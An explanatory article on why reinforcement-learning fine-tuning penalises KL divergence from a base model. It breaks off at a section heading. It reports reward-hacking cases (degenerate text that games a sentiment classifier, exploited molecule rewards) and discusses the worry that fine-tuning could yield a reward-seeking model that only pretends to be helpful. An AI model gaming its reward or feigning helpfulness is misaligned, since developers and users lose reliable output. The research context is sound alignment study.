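# Why Keep a Fine-Tuned Model Close to Its Base Model? The Competing Reasons

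## What does it mean to keep a fine-tuned model close to its base model?

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further to change how it responds, for instance so that it follows instructions, writes better summaries or solves harder mathematics problems. Developers often reward the model for better responses while penalising it for drifting from the original model. As of 2026, most systems that learn from human preferences used such a penalty, according to Lambert's *Regularization*, a chapter of an online textbook on the subject, although a number of recent recipes for reasoning models leave it out.

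Researchers agree on the practice but not on its purpose. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, remarked that the motivation for the penalty "is not widely understood", when several leading laboratories already relied on it. Researchers now give at least five reasons for the penalty, and which penalty a developer wants may depend on which reason they take seriously.

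### Language models and fine-tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response, so a model and a prompt together define a probability distribution over all possible responses. Here, two models are close when they give similar probabilities to the same responses, however much their weights differ.

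The base model is the model before the fine-tuning in question. It may only have been pretrained, meaning trained to predict the next token in a very large body of text, or it may already follow instructions. The model being fine-tuned is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good responses and adjust the model's weights to make those responses more probable. Reinforcement learning requires a way to score responses but no examples of good ones. The policy (the model being trained) generates responses, and the algorithm raises the probability of those that score well.

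When the score is meant to reflect human judgement, it usually comes from a reward model. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built one at OpenAI for summaries of Reddit posts. Labelers saw two summaries of a post and picked the better one. The reward model learned to score summaries so that the difference between two scores predicts which one a labeler will pick. A labeler should prefer the higher-scoring summary about 73% of the time when the gap is 1, and about 95% of the time when it is 3. After reinforcement learning against these scores, a model with 1.3 billion parameters wrote summaries that labelers preferred to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

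The reward can also come from a mechanical check, such as whether a final answer matches the known one or whether a program passes its tests. Developers call this a verifiable reward. Lambert's *Lecture 10* says that the training loop is the same and only the source of the reward differs. In both cases, training maximises the score, which is a proxy reward, in the hope of improving the true reward, which is the quality the designers want.

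### KL divergence and the penalty

The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. It is an average taken over samples from one distribution, P, of the logarithm of how much more probable each sample is under P than under another distribution, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · ln [P(y) / Q(y)]

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P) generally differ, so the divergence is not a true distance, though people often call it one.

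Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and that fine-tuning has shifted their probabilities as follows.

| Response | Base | Policy | ln(policy/base) | Share of KL(policy‖base) | Share of KL(base‖policy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.414 | −0.53 | −0.217 | 0.368 |
| B | 0.29 | 0.467 | 0.48 | 0.222 | −0.138 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.119 | 2.48 | 0.295 | −0.025 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | | 0.30 | 0.20 |

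Reverse KL, KL(policy‖base), averages over the policy's responses and is about 0.30 nats. Nearly all of it comes from C, which the base model almost never produces but the policy produces about one time in eight. Forward KL, KL(base‖policy), averages over the base model's responses and is about 0.20 nats. C contributes very little to it, and the largest term comes from A, the base model's most common response, which the policy produces less often.

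In an extreme case, a policy that never gives A but keeps B and C in their old proportion has a reverse KL of 1.20 nats and an infinite forward KL. Reverse KL thus mainly penalises new behaviour, while forward KL mainly penalises abandoned behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning also minimises a forward KL, as Lambert shows, but that KL runs from the training data to the policy and does not involve the base model.

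Reinforcement learning normally uses the reverse direction, with a reference model that is usually the base model. The objective is

expected reward − β · KL(policy‖reference)

where β, the penalty strength, sets how much reward must be gained to justify one nat of divergence. Let the rewards for A, B and C be 0, 1 and 3, and let β be 1. The base model earns an average reward of 0.32 and pays no penalty. The policy in the table earns 0.82 and pays 0.30, which leaves 0.52. A policy that always answered C would earn the full 3 but pay 4.61, for a net loss of 1.61. At β = 0.1 the same policy would pay only 0.46, and answering C every time would be very nearly the best choice.

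In practice, training subtracts the penalty from the reward of each response. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early OpenAI paper that applied the method to GPT-2, defines the modified reward as r − β ln(π/ρ), where π is the policy's probability of the response and ρ is the reference model's. In the example, response C loses 2.48 of its 3 points, B loses 0.48 of its 1, and A, which has become less likely, gains 0.53. All three end up at about 0.52, so moving probability from one to another would gain nothing. This policy is therefore the optimum for these rewards. It is known as the tilted distribution, and its probabilities are the base probabilities multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled to sum to one.

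A real model has far too many possible responses to list, so the training software estimates the divergence from samples. It takes text the policy has just generated, computes its log-probability under both models and averages the difference. A single sample can give a negative number, as A does in the table. The differences for each token add up over a whole response, so longer responses tend to show larger divergences.

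Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β, differing only in their random seed, could end at quite different divergences. In some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller raise or lower β, by at most 2% a step, until the policy settled at the target. For continuations of 24 tokens, their targets were 6 nats for making prose more vividly descriptive and 10 nats for making it more cheerful. At 10 nats, the policy's responses are, by geometric average, about 22,000 times more probable under the policy than under the reference.

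Here, "anchor" means any method that keeps the policy near a reference model. Anchors include penalties, hard limits on divergence, and mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning, as OpenAI did for its instruction-following model InstructGPT.

### Base model, previous step and sampler

Papers on reinforcement learning for language models often measure drift from different things, though they use the terms "KL control", "trust regions" and "divergence regularization" in ways that suggest a single practice.

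The objective above penalizes divergence from the base model. The base model normally stays fixed as the reference, so the penalty reflects all the change since training began.

A trust region limits how far the policy may diverge from the last update in one round of learning. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, the algorithm used in both of the OpenAI projects above. PPO collects a batch of samples, makes several passes of learning over it and then starts again from the new policy. Because the samples come from the old policy, they are a poor guide once the new one has moved far from it. PPO therefore removes the incentive to change the probability of a sampled action by more than a set proportion, typically 20%. An alternative version penalises KL(old‖new).

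The experiments behind PPO show that clipping and KL penalties have little to do with a base model. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the method on seven simulated robotics tasks, starting from random policies that had nothing worth preserving. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result on each task gets 1. Clipping at 20% averaged 0.82, the best KL penalty averaged 0.74, and the version with neither averaged −0.39.

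Limiting the size of each update doesn't limit the total change either. If each update can raise a probability by a fifth of its current value, fourteen updates are enough to take response C from 0.01 to 0.119, and the trust region allows further increases after that.

The policy being trained diverges from the sampler because large training systems keep two copies of the policy. An inference engine, built for speed, generates the responses, and a training engine computes the updates. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two engines can assign different probabilities to the same tokens even when their weights are identical, because their numerical calculations differ. Systems also split one large batch of responses into several updates, so by the later updates the policy is no longer the same as the copy that generated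 the responses.

Qi and colleagues tested which copy matters by training a small reasoning model on 1,460 math problems it was known to be able to solve, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. Without a trust region, the mismatch between the engines grew until performance collapsed. With a trust region measured from the sampler's probabilities, training stayed stable and reached near-perfect reward. When they instead measured it from probabilities that the training engine had recomputed with the same weights, performance collapsed again. The experiment is small, but it isolates the choice of anchor, and the anchor that kept training stable was the sampler rather than the base model.

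Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, build on this result with a method called Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization. The divergence is again measured from the policy that generated the data. At the first update of a run, the base model, the previous policy and the sampler are the same model apart from numerical error, which may contribute to the confusion. After a thousand updates, the policy can be far from the base model and still very close to the previous policy and the sampler. The reasons for staying close to a base model therefore do not justify a trust region, and evidence that training needs a trust region does not support those reasons.

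### How the reasons multiplied

In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) made an early case for keeping a fine-tuned model close to its pretrained version. They trained a small network on melodies from 30,000 songs, then used reinforcement learning to make its tunes obey rules of music theory. They treated the pretrained network as a "prior policy" and penalised KL divergence from it, with the stated aims of keeping the information learned from data and keeping the samples diverse. They also cautioned that hand-written rewards often "cannot be fully trusted". They contrasted their method with earlier work that used the previous iteration's policy as the prior, so even this early paper distinguished staying close to a base model from staying within a trust region.

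The results supported part of the argument. The pretrained network repeated notes too often, a fault that affected 63% of its output, and reinforcement learning almost eliminated this. A comparison network trained only on the rules drifted so far that the pretrained network gave its notes about the same probability as random ones. The penalised networks stayed closer to the data.

A second experiment, on strings that encode drug-like molecules, was less successful. Jaques and colleagues noticed that the model could exploit the reward by writing "N" repeatedly or by producing long chains of carbon, so they patched the reward by hand. The tuned model still favoured simplistic molecules, and its average score for drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417. They explained this partly by the high probability of carbon under the pretrained network. A penalty for moving away from the pretrained network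 offers little protection when that network already gives high probability to outputs that exploit the reward.

Ziegler and colleagues carried the penalty over to GPT-2 and named three purposes for it. It acts as an entropy bonus, which favours varied output. It keeps the policy near "the range where r is valid", where r is the reward model. In the style tasks, it also helps define the task, since the labelers judged only style and the penalty had to supply "coherence and topicality". Unlike the other two, this last purpose relies on the base model for something the designers had deliberately left out of the reward.

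Without the penalty, a model trained to score well on an automatic sentiment classifier produced strings such as "instantly easily easily easily", which the classifier rated 99.97% positive. Adding only an entropy bonus made the gibberish more varied. The penalty, KL(policy‖reference), equals the average of −ln ρ over the policy's responses, minus the policy's entropy. It therefore favours both variety and text to which the reference model assigns high probability. The entropy bonus still gave gibberish because it rewarded only variety.

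An accident in the same project showed that closeness to the base model can keep text coherent without affecting what the model is trained to do. A coding error flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so the policy was trained to get the lowest ratings while still being held to natural language. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt.

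A year later Stiennon and colleagues gave the penalty two purposes. The first was again the entropy bonus, which encourages exploration and keeps the policy from "collapsing to a single mode". The second was to keep outputs from becoming "too different from those that the reward model has seen during training". They no longer listed coherence, presumably because labelers now judged whole summaries and the reward covered it. The reference model had also changed, from a general language model to one that supervised fine-tuning had already taught to summarise. They had direct evidence for the second purpose. As they loosened the penalty, labelers' opinion of the summaries first rose and then fell, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

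Neither OpenAI list includes preserving what the model had learned, the first aim in *Sequence Tutor*. Korbak and colleagues then generalised the worry about collapse. They argued that even a perfect reward would drive an unpenalised policy to put all its probability on the single best response, whereas a language model should give varied responses. In their view, the penalty belongs in the objective from the start because fine-tuning should update a distribution rather than replace it. None of these four papers justifies the penalty on the grounds that a small change is easier to inspect. That reason is of a different kind because it concerns the people who have to check the model.

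Put in a sentence each, the five reasons are these:

1. The base model is a prior over plausible responses, and the reward is evidence that should revise it without discarding it.
2. The base model has knowledge and skills that the reward does not measure, and a policy that stays near it is less likely to lose them.
3. The reward model learned from responses like the base model's, so its scores become less accurate as the policy's responses grow unlike those.
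4. Every practical reward contains errors, training moves the policy towards responses that profit from them, and a limit on divergence limits how far this can go.
5. A model that differs little from one its developers already know leaves them less new behaviour to examine.

People often conflate the claim about the reward model's accuracy with the claim about reward hacking, which is gaining reward through behaviour that the designers do not want. Suppose that response C in the example is worthless and deserves 0 but scores 3. One possible cause is that the base model gave C only once in a hundred responses, so the reward model was trained on few examples of it and scored it inaccurately. New comparisons that include C would correct the score, and Ziegler and colleagues collected new labels during training for this purpose.

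Another possible cause is a loophole in a mechanical test. The test then mis-scores C by the same amount near the base model as far from it, and more data from the policy won't change that score. Moving away from the base model only changes how often the policy produces C. At β = 1, C rises from 1% of responses to 12%, but B, which really is worth 1 point, also becomes more common, and the true average reward improves from 0.29 to 0.47. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy gives C 59% of the time and B only 31%. The average score climbs from 0.82 to 2.07, while the true average reward falls back to 0.31.

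## Is the base model a prior that the reward should update?

Korbak and colleagues defend the penalty without assuming the reward is flawed. A language model that writes one response and stops makes a single choice, so without a penalty the best policy always gives the highest-scoring response, which is C in the running example.

Without a penalty for moving away from the base model, training on a reward pushes the model towards always giving the single highest-scoring response. "RL with KL Penalties Is Better Viewed as Bayesian Inference" calls this distribution collapse. Better exploration would only help the model find that response sooner, and a more accurate reward would only change which response scores highest. The paper cites earlier experiments in translation, summarisation, story writing and code generation, in which training without the penalty made text less varied and less fluent.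 Faulty rewards probably contributed to the loss of fluency too, since a perfect reward would not give garbled text the highest score.

A user who asks for a summary or a proof may want only the best response, and Korbak and colleagues concede that there is a case for this. They reply that a full distribution lets developers measure how uncertain the model is. Developers can also draw several responses and combine them, for example by taking the most common answer, which often works better than taking the single most probable response. These are reasons to keep some spread of responses, but not specifically the base model's spread. A developer who wants ten different stories, for example, could score sets of ten and reward variety directly. Staying close to the base model is justified only if its probabilities contain information that the reward lacks.

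### From the penalty to a posterior

With the base model as the reference model ρ, the tilted distribution is

p(y) = ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof that this is the optimum of penalised training. It starts from the policy's divergence from p and substitutes the definition of p:

KL(π‖p) = KL(π‖ρ) − (average reward)/β + ln Z

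Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

average reward − β · KL(π‖ρ) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖p)

The left side is the training objective. On the right, β · ln Z does not depend on the policy, so the only way to raise the objective is to reduce the divergence of π from p. That divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals p, so p is the single best policy. The divergence from p is separate from the one in the penalty, which measures how far the policy has moved from the base model.

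In the example at β = 1, β · ln Z is 0.52. The base model is 0.20 nats from p, so its score is 0.52 − 0.20 = 0.32. A policy that always answers C is 2.13 nats from p, so its score is 0.52 − 2.13 = −1.61. These match the scores we got by subtracting the penalty directly.

Bayes' rule has the same form as the tilted distribution. It multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by a likelihood, the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, and rescales the results into a posterior. Korbak and colleagues treat the base model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. In their derivation, they set β to 1 and imagine an event, "this response is optimal", whose probability is exp(r). Rewards must then be zero or less, because a probability can't exceed 1. For instance, if r is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, then exp(r) is that probability, and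 the posterior is the base model's distribution over texts given that they are inoffensive.

Any reward with a maximum can meet the requirement, because subtracting a constant from every reward changes Z but not p. Subtracting 3 turns the example's rewards into −3, −2 and 0. The posterior is then the distribution of the responses that remain after drawing from the base model and keeping each A with a probability of 5%, each B with a probability of 14% and every C. About 8% of the draws are kept, and of those 41% are A, 47% are B and 12% are C.

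A smaller β makes the filter harsher:

| β | A | B | C | Average reward | KL(policy‖base), nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.414 | 0.467 | 0.119 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.102 | 0.312 | 0.587 | 2.07 | 2.21 |
| 0.25 | 0.0004 | 0.0096 | 0.990 | 2.98 | 4.51 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4.61 |

A neural network may be unable to match p exactly, so training adjusts the weights to bring it as close as possible in reverse KL. Statisticians call this variational inference. Korbak and colleagues think their view is useful mainly because it separates choosing the target distribution from approximating it, so a bad choice of target can be distinguished from a bad approximation.

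### Is exp(reward/β) a likelihood?

The analogy to Bayesian updating is exact when the reward is the logarithm of a probability, but most rewards aren't. A reward model trained on comparisons produces scores whose differences are log-odds. If a labeler prefers response C to response A about 95% of the time, the odds are 20 to 1, and at β = 1 the tilt multiplies the base model's odds of C against A by 20. If the evidence were instead that a labeler compared a response with A and preferred it, Bayes' rule would multiply those odds by only 1.9, because that would happen 95% of the time for C and 50% of the time for another copy of A.

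Bayes' rule has no term corresponding to β either, since the likelihood already determines how far the evidence should move the prior. If exp(r) is a probability, exp(r/β) raises it to the power 1/β. A β of 0.25 would be right if four independent judges had each approved the response with that probability. With one judge, it counts that judge's verdict four times. Training again on the same reward, with the first result as the new reference, also double-counts the evidence. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view offers little guidance on choosing such settings.

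Dymetman proposes choosing β from the share of correct answers that the developer wants, for rewards that are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the base model is right with probability a and the target is m, then

1/β = ln [m/(1 − m)] + ln [(1 − a)/a]

To reach 90% correct, a base model that starts at 10% needs a β of 0.23, and one that starts at 50% needs 0.45. One that starts at 90% needs no update, so β is infinite. The same β therefore leads to different accuracy for different base models. Dymetman's rule gives β a clear meaning, but it sets β from the desired accuracy, whereas a Bayesian would let the evidence determine the final accuracy.

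In ordinary inference, more evidence gradually overwhelms the prior. But a reward model trained on ten times as many comparisons may become more accurate without its scores growing larger, and the base model then keeps the same weight unless someone lowers β.

Korbak and colleagues note that their view doesn't explain why, in earlier experiments, the average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the base model. The tilted distribution does produce this pattern in the simple case where rewards under the base model are normally distributed. The gain in average reward is then σ·√(2·KL), where σ is the standard deviation of those rewards. This is some evidence that the posterior describes what training does, but it doesn't help to choose β.

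### Is the base model's distribution worth keeping?

A prior over responses should reflect how likely each one is to be good before anyone has scored it, but the base model's probabilities reflect how often each one would follow the prompt in text like its training data. The two differ wherever bad text is common, and Korbak and colleagues themselves start from the fact that language models reproduce offensive, biased and dishonest writing. In the example, A has the lowest reward, yet the base model produces it 70% of the time and the posterior at β = 1 still produces it 41% of the time. At that β, C would be as common as A only if its reward exceeded A's by ln 70, or about 4.25.

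*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) treats this pull towards the base model as a defect. By its standard, a policy should favour one response over another as often as the reward model predicts people would. If A and C were the only possible responses, labelers would choose C 95% of the time, but the policy at β = 1 would produce C only 22% of the time. Replacing KL with another divergence of the same general family does not remove this discrepancy, because the discrepancy comes from having a reference model at all.

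Whether to call this a bias or a prior depends on whether the base model's frequencies add useful evidence to the reward. They did when Ziegler and colleagues had labelers judge only the style of a text, because the reference model supplied the coherence that the reward ignored. But if C is the correct answer to a hard problem that the base model rarely solves, its rarity is not evidence that it is wrong.

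*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) makes a different case for the prior. It treats a pretrained model as a predictor of what the world would show through a set of "cameras", which for a language model means the process that collected its training text. The paper proposes getting useful and safe work from such a model by conditioning it, which means asking what it would predict if certain observations held. A prompt does this directly, while a reward can express conditions that are hard to write as a prompt, such as "some text that meets these criteria". On this plan, the base model can be a good prior even if it predicts a lot of bad text, because its value lies in what it has learned about the world, and a suitable condition would select the good text.

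The plan works only if the model is still a predictor after fine-tuning. Hubinger and colleagues call this assumption the RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) conditioning hypothesis and consider it plausible but uncertain. They worry that fine-tuning could instead produce an agent that pursues high reward, possibly by deception. Korbak's result would support the hypothesis if real training came close to the theoretical optimum. This is partly why Hubinger and colleagues recommend the penalty, though they suspect that stopping training early has much the same effect. They also recommend asking people for the probability that an output has some property and using its logarithm as the reward, which makes exp(r) a true likelihood. If that isn't possible, they suggest bounding the reward. If all rewards lie within a range of width R, training to the optimum cannot multiply the odds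 between two responses by more than exp(R/β).

However, Korbak's result describes how often the optimal policy gives each response, not how the network produces it. A predictor and an agent could give identical responses in training and behave differently elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues describe one way training could produce an agent. To predict people, a model needs some way to represent goals and plans, and training on a narrow reward might lead it to use the same machinery to choose its own outputs. Even if training produces a predictor, we may not be able to tell from the reward which condition its predictions are based on. High scores for helpfulness fit both "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful".

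They also noticed that fine-tuned models give a narrower range of responses than pretrained ones, and took this as a sign that real training departs from Korbak's optimum. That inference fails if the optimum is itself narrow.

### Targets that are already collapsed

Dividing the tilted probability of one response by that of another cancels Z. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the result to work out what the penalised objective asks for:

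ln [p(y₁)/p(y₂)] = ln [ρ(y₁)/ρ(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β

At β = 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰⁰, or more than 10⁴³. A policy that reached this optimum would have collapsed in the way Korbak and colleagues feared, despite the penalty. When two responses earn the same reward, the last term disappears, and the optimal policy keeps the base model's odds at every β. If the base model gives one correct solution fifteen times as often as another, so does the optimal policy, and weakening the penalty does not change that ratio.

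In this account, β determines how much extra reward is needed to offset a lower probability under the base model. B and C become equally common at β = 2/ln 29, or about 0.59. The policy produces B more often than C when the penalty is stronger than this, and less often when it is weaker. GX-Chen and colleagues tested such a prediction in a small simulation with two high-reward regions. The formula predicted a crossover at β = 0.132, and the region the trained policy favored changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

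Penalising forward KL instead does not guarantee more variety. The optimum becomes β · ρ(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant greater than the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. At β = 1 in the example, the optimal model produces C 62% of the time, compared with 12% under the reverse penalty. Equally rewarded responses again keep the same odds relative to each other as in the base model.

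GX-Chen and colleagues then trained a model with 3 billion parameters to answer either "1" or "2", with a reward of 1 for each. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary penalty ended with a single answer, usually "1", which the base model already favoured. By their formula, equal rewards should have left the base model's odds unchanged, so a run that stopped giving "2" went further than predicted, unless the base model hardly ever gave "2". *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure to collapse to the expected-reward term itself, which the penalty only opposes and which developers must balance by careful tuning.

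The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation or MARA, changes the rewards so that the optimum is varied. The developer sets a threshold for a good response. Within each batch, the algorithm finds the good response z that the reference model considers most probable, and gives every good response y the reward

r(z) + β · ln [ρ(z)/ρ(y)]

Rarer responses receive a larger bonus, which exactly offsets the lower probability the reference model assigns them. With a threshold of 1 and β = 0.25, B's reward stays at 1, C's reward becomes 1.84, and the optimal policy produces each 49% of the time.

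In the "1" or "2" task, many MARA runs gave the two answers almost equally often without losing accuracy, but the gains elsewhere were smaller. On open-ended questions, a chat model averaged 3.96 and 3.88 distinct kinds of answer after training with two standard algorithms. With MARA, it averaged 4.14 under a reverse penalty and 4.62 under a forward one, with standard errors of about 0.25. A measure of diversity in meaning did not improve. In two drug-design tasks, MARA found 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules on average.

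MARA achieves this variety by cancelling the prior among the good responses. The base model still sets the odds among responses below the threshold, which developers want least. A developer who thinks the base model's preferences are worth updating would presumably want to keep its preferences among good responses too. MARA therefore suits developers who value variety more than they trust the base model.

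### Right-or-wrong rewards

The policy in the example converges on C as β shrinks because C alone has the highest reward. A verifiable reward usually produces ties, because every correct answer gets 1 and every wrong one gets 0. Dymetman points out that without a penalty, the objective gives no reason to prefer a policy that varies among all the correct answers over one that repeats a single correct answer, since both earn the full reward.

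Even a very weak penalty breaks the tie. The tilt multiplies every correct answer's weight by exp(1/β), so the wrong answers lose all their probability as β approaches zero. The result is the filtered model, which is the base model's distribution with the wrong answers removed and the rest rescaled. It has the smallest divergence from the base model of any policy that is always correct. That divergence is −ln a, where a is the base model's share of correct answers. If B and C are both correct, the filtered model gives B 97% of the time and C 3%, the same ratio as in the base model, and its divergence is 1.20 nats.

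The filtered model is strictly a Bayesian posterior, since it is the base model conditioned on being right. Korbak and colleagues had suggested the same kind of target for absolute rules, such as requiring that a chatbot never swear but letting it otherwise talk as before. Hubinger and colleagues would also want this kind of target when the reward only checks whether a condition holds.

Developers cannot train a policy toward the filtered model by directly minimizing reverse KL, because KL(policy‖filtered model) is infinite for any ordinary language model. Such a model gives every response at least a tiny probability, including wrong answers that have zero probability under the filtered model. Developers can only approach the filtered model through tilted distributions with smaller and smaller β, and Dymetman argues that a policy too limited to represent those distributions may not end up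 close to the filtered model.

In a toy example, a model writes sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of 0, 1 and 2, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. The base model is correct about 35% of the time. The policy chooses each token based only on the previous one, so it has no access to the first token when it chooses the third. It can still produce correct sequences by repeating the same token. At β = 0.2, the sequences 000, 111 and 222 make up 97% of its output. At β = 0.1, 000 alone makes up 97%. Accuracy approaches 100%, but the six correct sequences that don't repeat a single token almost disappear, although they account for about 49% of the filtered model's output.

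The same limited family contains policies much closer to the filtered model. Minimising the forward KL from the filtered model finds one of them, but that policy is right only 39% of the time, hardly better than the base model. No policy in this family can match both the accuracy and the variety of the filtered model, and training with a weak penalty loses the variety.

It isn't clear how much of this applies to large models. Earlier theoretical work found cases where no token-by-token model can match the filtered distribution, even for simple checks, but Dymetman offers collapse as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem. Another result from the toy model may matter more for large models. A richer policy that could represent the filtered model also collapsed when training started from the base model with a very weak penalty, because early training towards correct answers led it to a narrow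 solution. Starting from a policy trained with a moderate penalty greatly reduced the problem.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, likewise attribute the loss of diversity in reasoning models to reverse KL. They train towards the filtered model with divergences that range between forward and reverse KL, and Dymetman, one of the paper's authors, reports that those closer to forward KL preserve more diversity. *Beyond Mode Collapse* also attributes the loss to reverse KL and trains with an approximation of forward KL.

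GX-Chen and colleagues object that a sufficiently flexible policy reaches the same target whichever direction of KL it minimises. Both sides can be right, since they describe the two kinds of failure that Korbak and colleagues distinguished: choosing a bad target and approximating a good one poorly. A better approximation won't fix a collapsed target. The direction of KL matters when the target is good but the policy can't match it exactly, because it determines how the policy differs from the target.

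### When the base model works as a prior

Korbak and colleagues credit the penalty with keeping the base model's fluency and diversity. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every response some probability, the optimal policy does too, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse. But a response with a probability of one in 10⁴³ will never appear in practice. More usefully, the penalty preserves the base model's variety among equally rewarded responses, which unpenalised training need not do. When rewards differ, how much variety remains depends on the size of the differences relative to β.

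Korbak and colleagues also argue that the method succeeds because it minimises a divergence, not because it maximises reward. They say that reward maximisation alone degenerates, while other methods that match a target distribution work well without reinforcement learning. Their argument supports choosing the target carefully, but it gives little support to a weak penalty on widely varying rewards, because such a penalty specifies nearly the same target as no penalty.

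The Bayesian reason therefore applies when a developer wants a distribution of responses and the base model's odds reflect differences in quality that the reward leaves out. This is more likely for open-ended writing than for hard problems the base model usually gets wrong, and when earlier fine-tuning has taught the base model to respond well. The reward should be a log-probability, or the developer needs another basis for choosing β. Reward gaps among responses worth keeping should be no more than a few times β, since a gap of 5β multiplies the odds by about 150. The policy must also be able to represent the target distribution, and training must be able to reach it. With right-or-wrong rewards and a β of 0.001, the optimum preserves only the base model's odds among the correct answers.

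## Does staying close preserve what the model could already do?

Training a neural network on one task often makes it worse at others, because the same weights serve all of them. Researchers call this forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when the loss is severe. For example, fine-tuning a language model on chemistry questions can weaken its programming ability, its general knowledge or its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The reward usually measures none of these, so they can decline without lowering it.

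A policy identical to the base model would keep all the base model's abilities, but a KL penalty measures how close the two are only on the prompts used in training. Suppose the prompt with responses A, B and C is the only one in training, and the base model can also translate French. The objective has no term for French prompts, so the policy could have a penalty of zero and still translate badly.

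The penalty can protect French only through the shared weights. It will protect abilities that nobody is measuring if weight changes that barely affect behaviour on the training prompts also tend to leave other behaviour alone, but it won't protect French if the weights can change in ways that affect French and hardly show on those prompts.

### A stronger penalty or more pretraining data?

OpenAI's researchers encountered forgetting when they built InstructGPT from GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations written by labelers. They then trained it with PPO against a reward model, with a penalty (β = 0.02) for diverging from the supervised model. Labelers preferred the result, but its scores on several public benchmarks fell. Ouyang and colleagues called such losses an "alignment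 tax" and worried that the losses would give people a reason to use more capable but less aligned models.

To address this, they mixed pretraining into the reinforcement learning by adding a term to the objective that rewards the policy for giving high probability to text from GPT-3's training data. They used eight such texts for every response the policy generated. The table gives scores for the largest models, with 175 billion parameters, when the prompt includes a few worked examples.

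| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised only | PPO with penalty | PPO with penalty and pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reading with arithmetic (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a likely continuation (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

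The supervised model in the table differs slightly from the reference model, which was trained less on the demonstrations and with some pretraining text mixed in. But the supervised model's scores suggest that the reference model could still do these tasks. The PPO policy lost much of that ability even though its training penalized divergence from the reference model.

Ouyang and colleagues then tested whether a stronger penalty would be enough. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, they removed the pretraining term, made the original GPT model the reference, and raised β as far as 2.0, a hundred times its usual value. Scores on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. Giving the pretraining term enough weight restored both scores and reduced the reward only slightly. They concluded that the pretraining data were critical for keeping the old abilities.

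However, this comparison changes two things at once. The pretraining term covers a far wider range of text than the customers' prompts, and it evaluates the policy on real text, whereas the penalty compares the policy with another model on the policy's own responses. A KL penalty computed on pretraining text would have shown which difference mattered. The penalty still improved labelers' ratings. Even with pretraining data in the mix, they gave poor ratings to models trained with β = 0, and the best values of β were around 0.01 to 0.02.

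Mixing in pretraining data did not restore all of the lost performance either. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, the supervised model 15.8, and the final InstructGPT 15.2. Most of that loss occurred during supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, before reinforcement learning, so a penalty that kept the final model close to the supervised model could not have prevented it.

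The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), on Alibaba's Qwen models, reports a better result with the penalty. A penalty of β = 0.04 dealt adequately with the alignment tax on tests of common sense and reading comprehension, including the kind of test where InstructGPT's penalty failed. The report excludes code and mathematics from this claim. The Qwen team also used pretraining data, and found that too much weight on it interfered with learning from the reward model, while too little hardly reduced the tax. They limited their finding to "this specific reward model", and how much a penalty protects may well depend on what the reward favours.

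### Predicting forgetting from the new task alone

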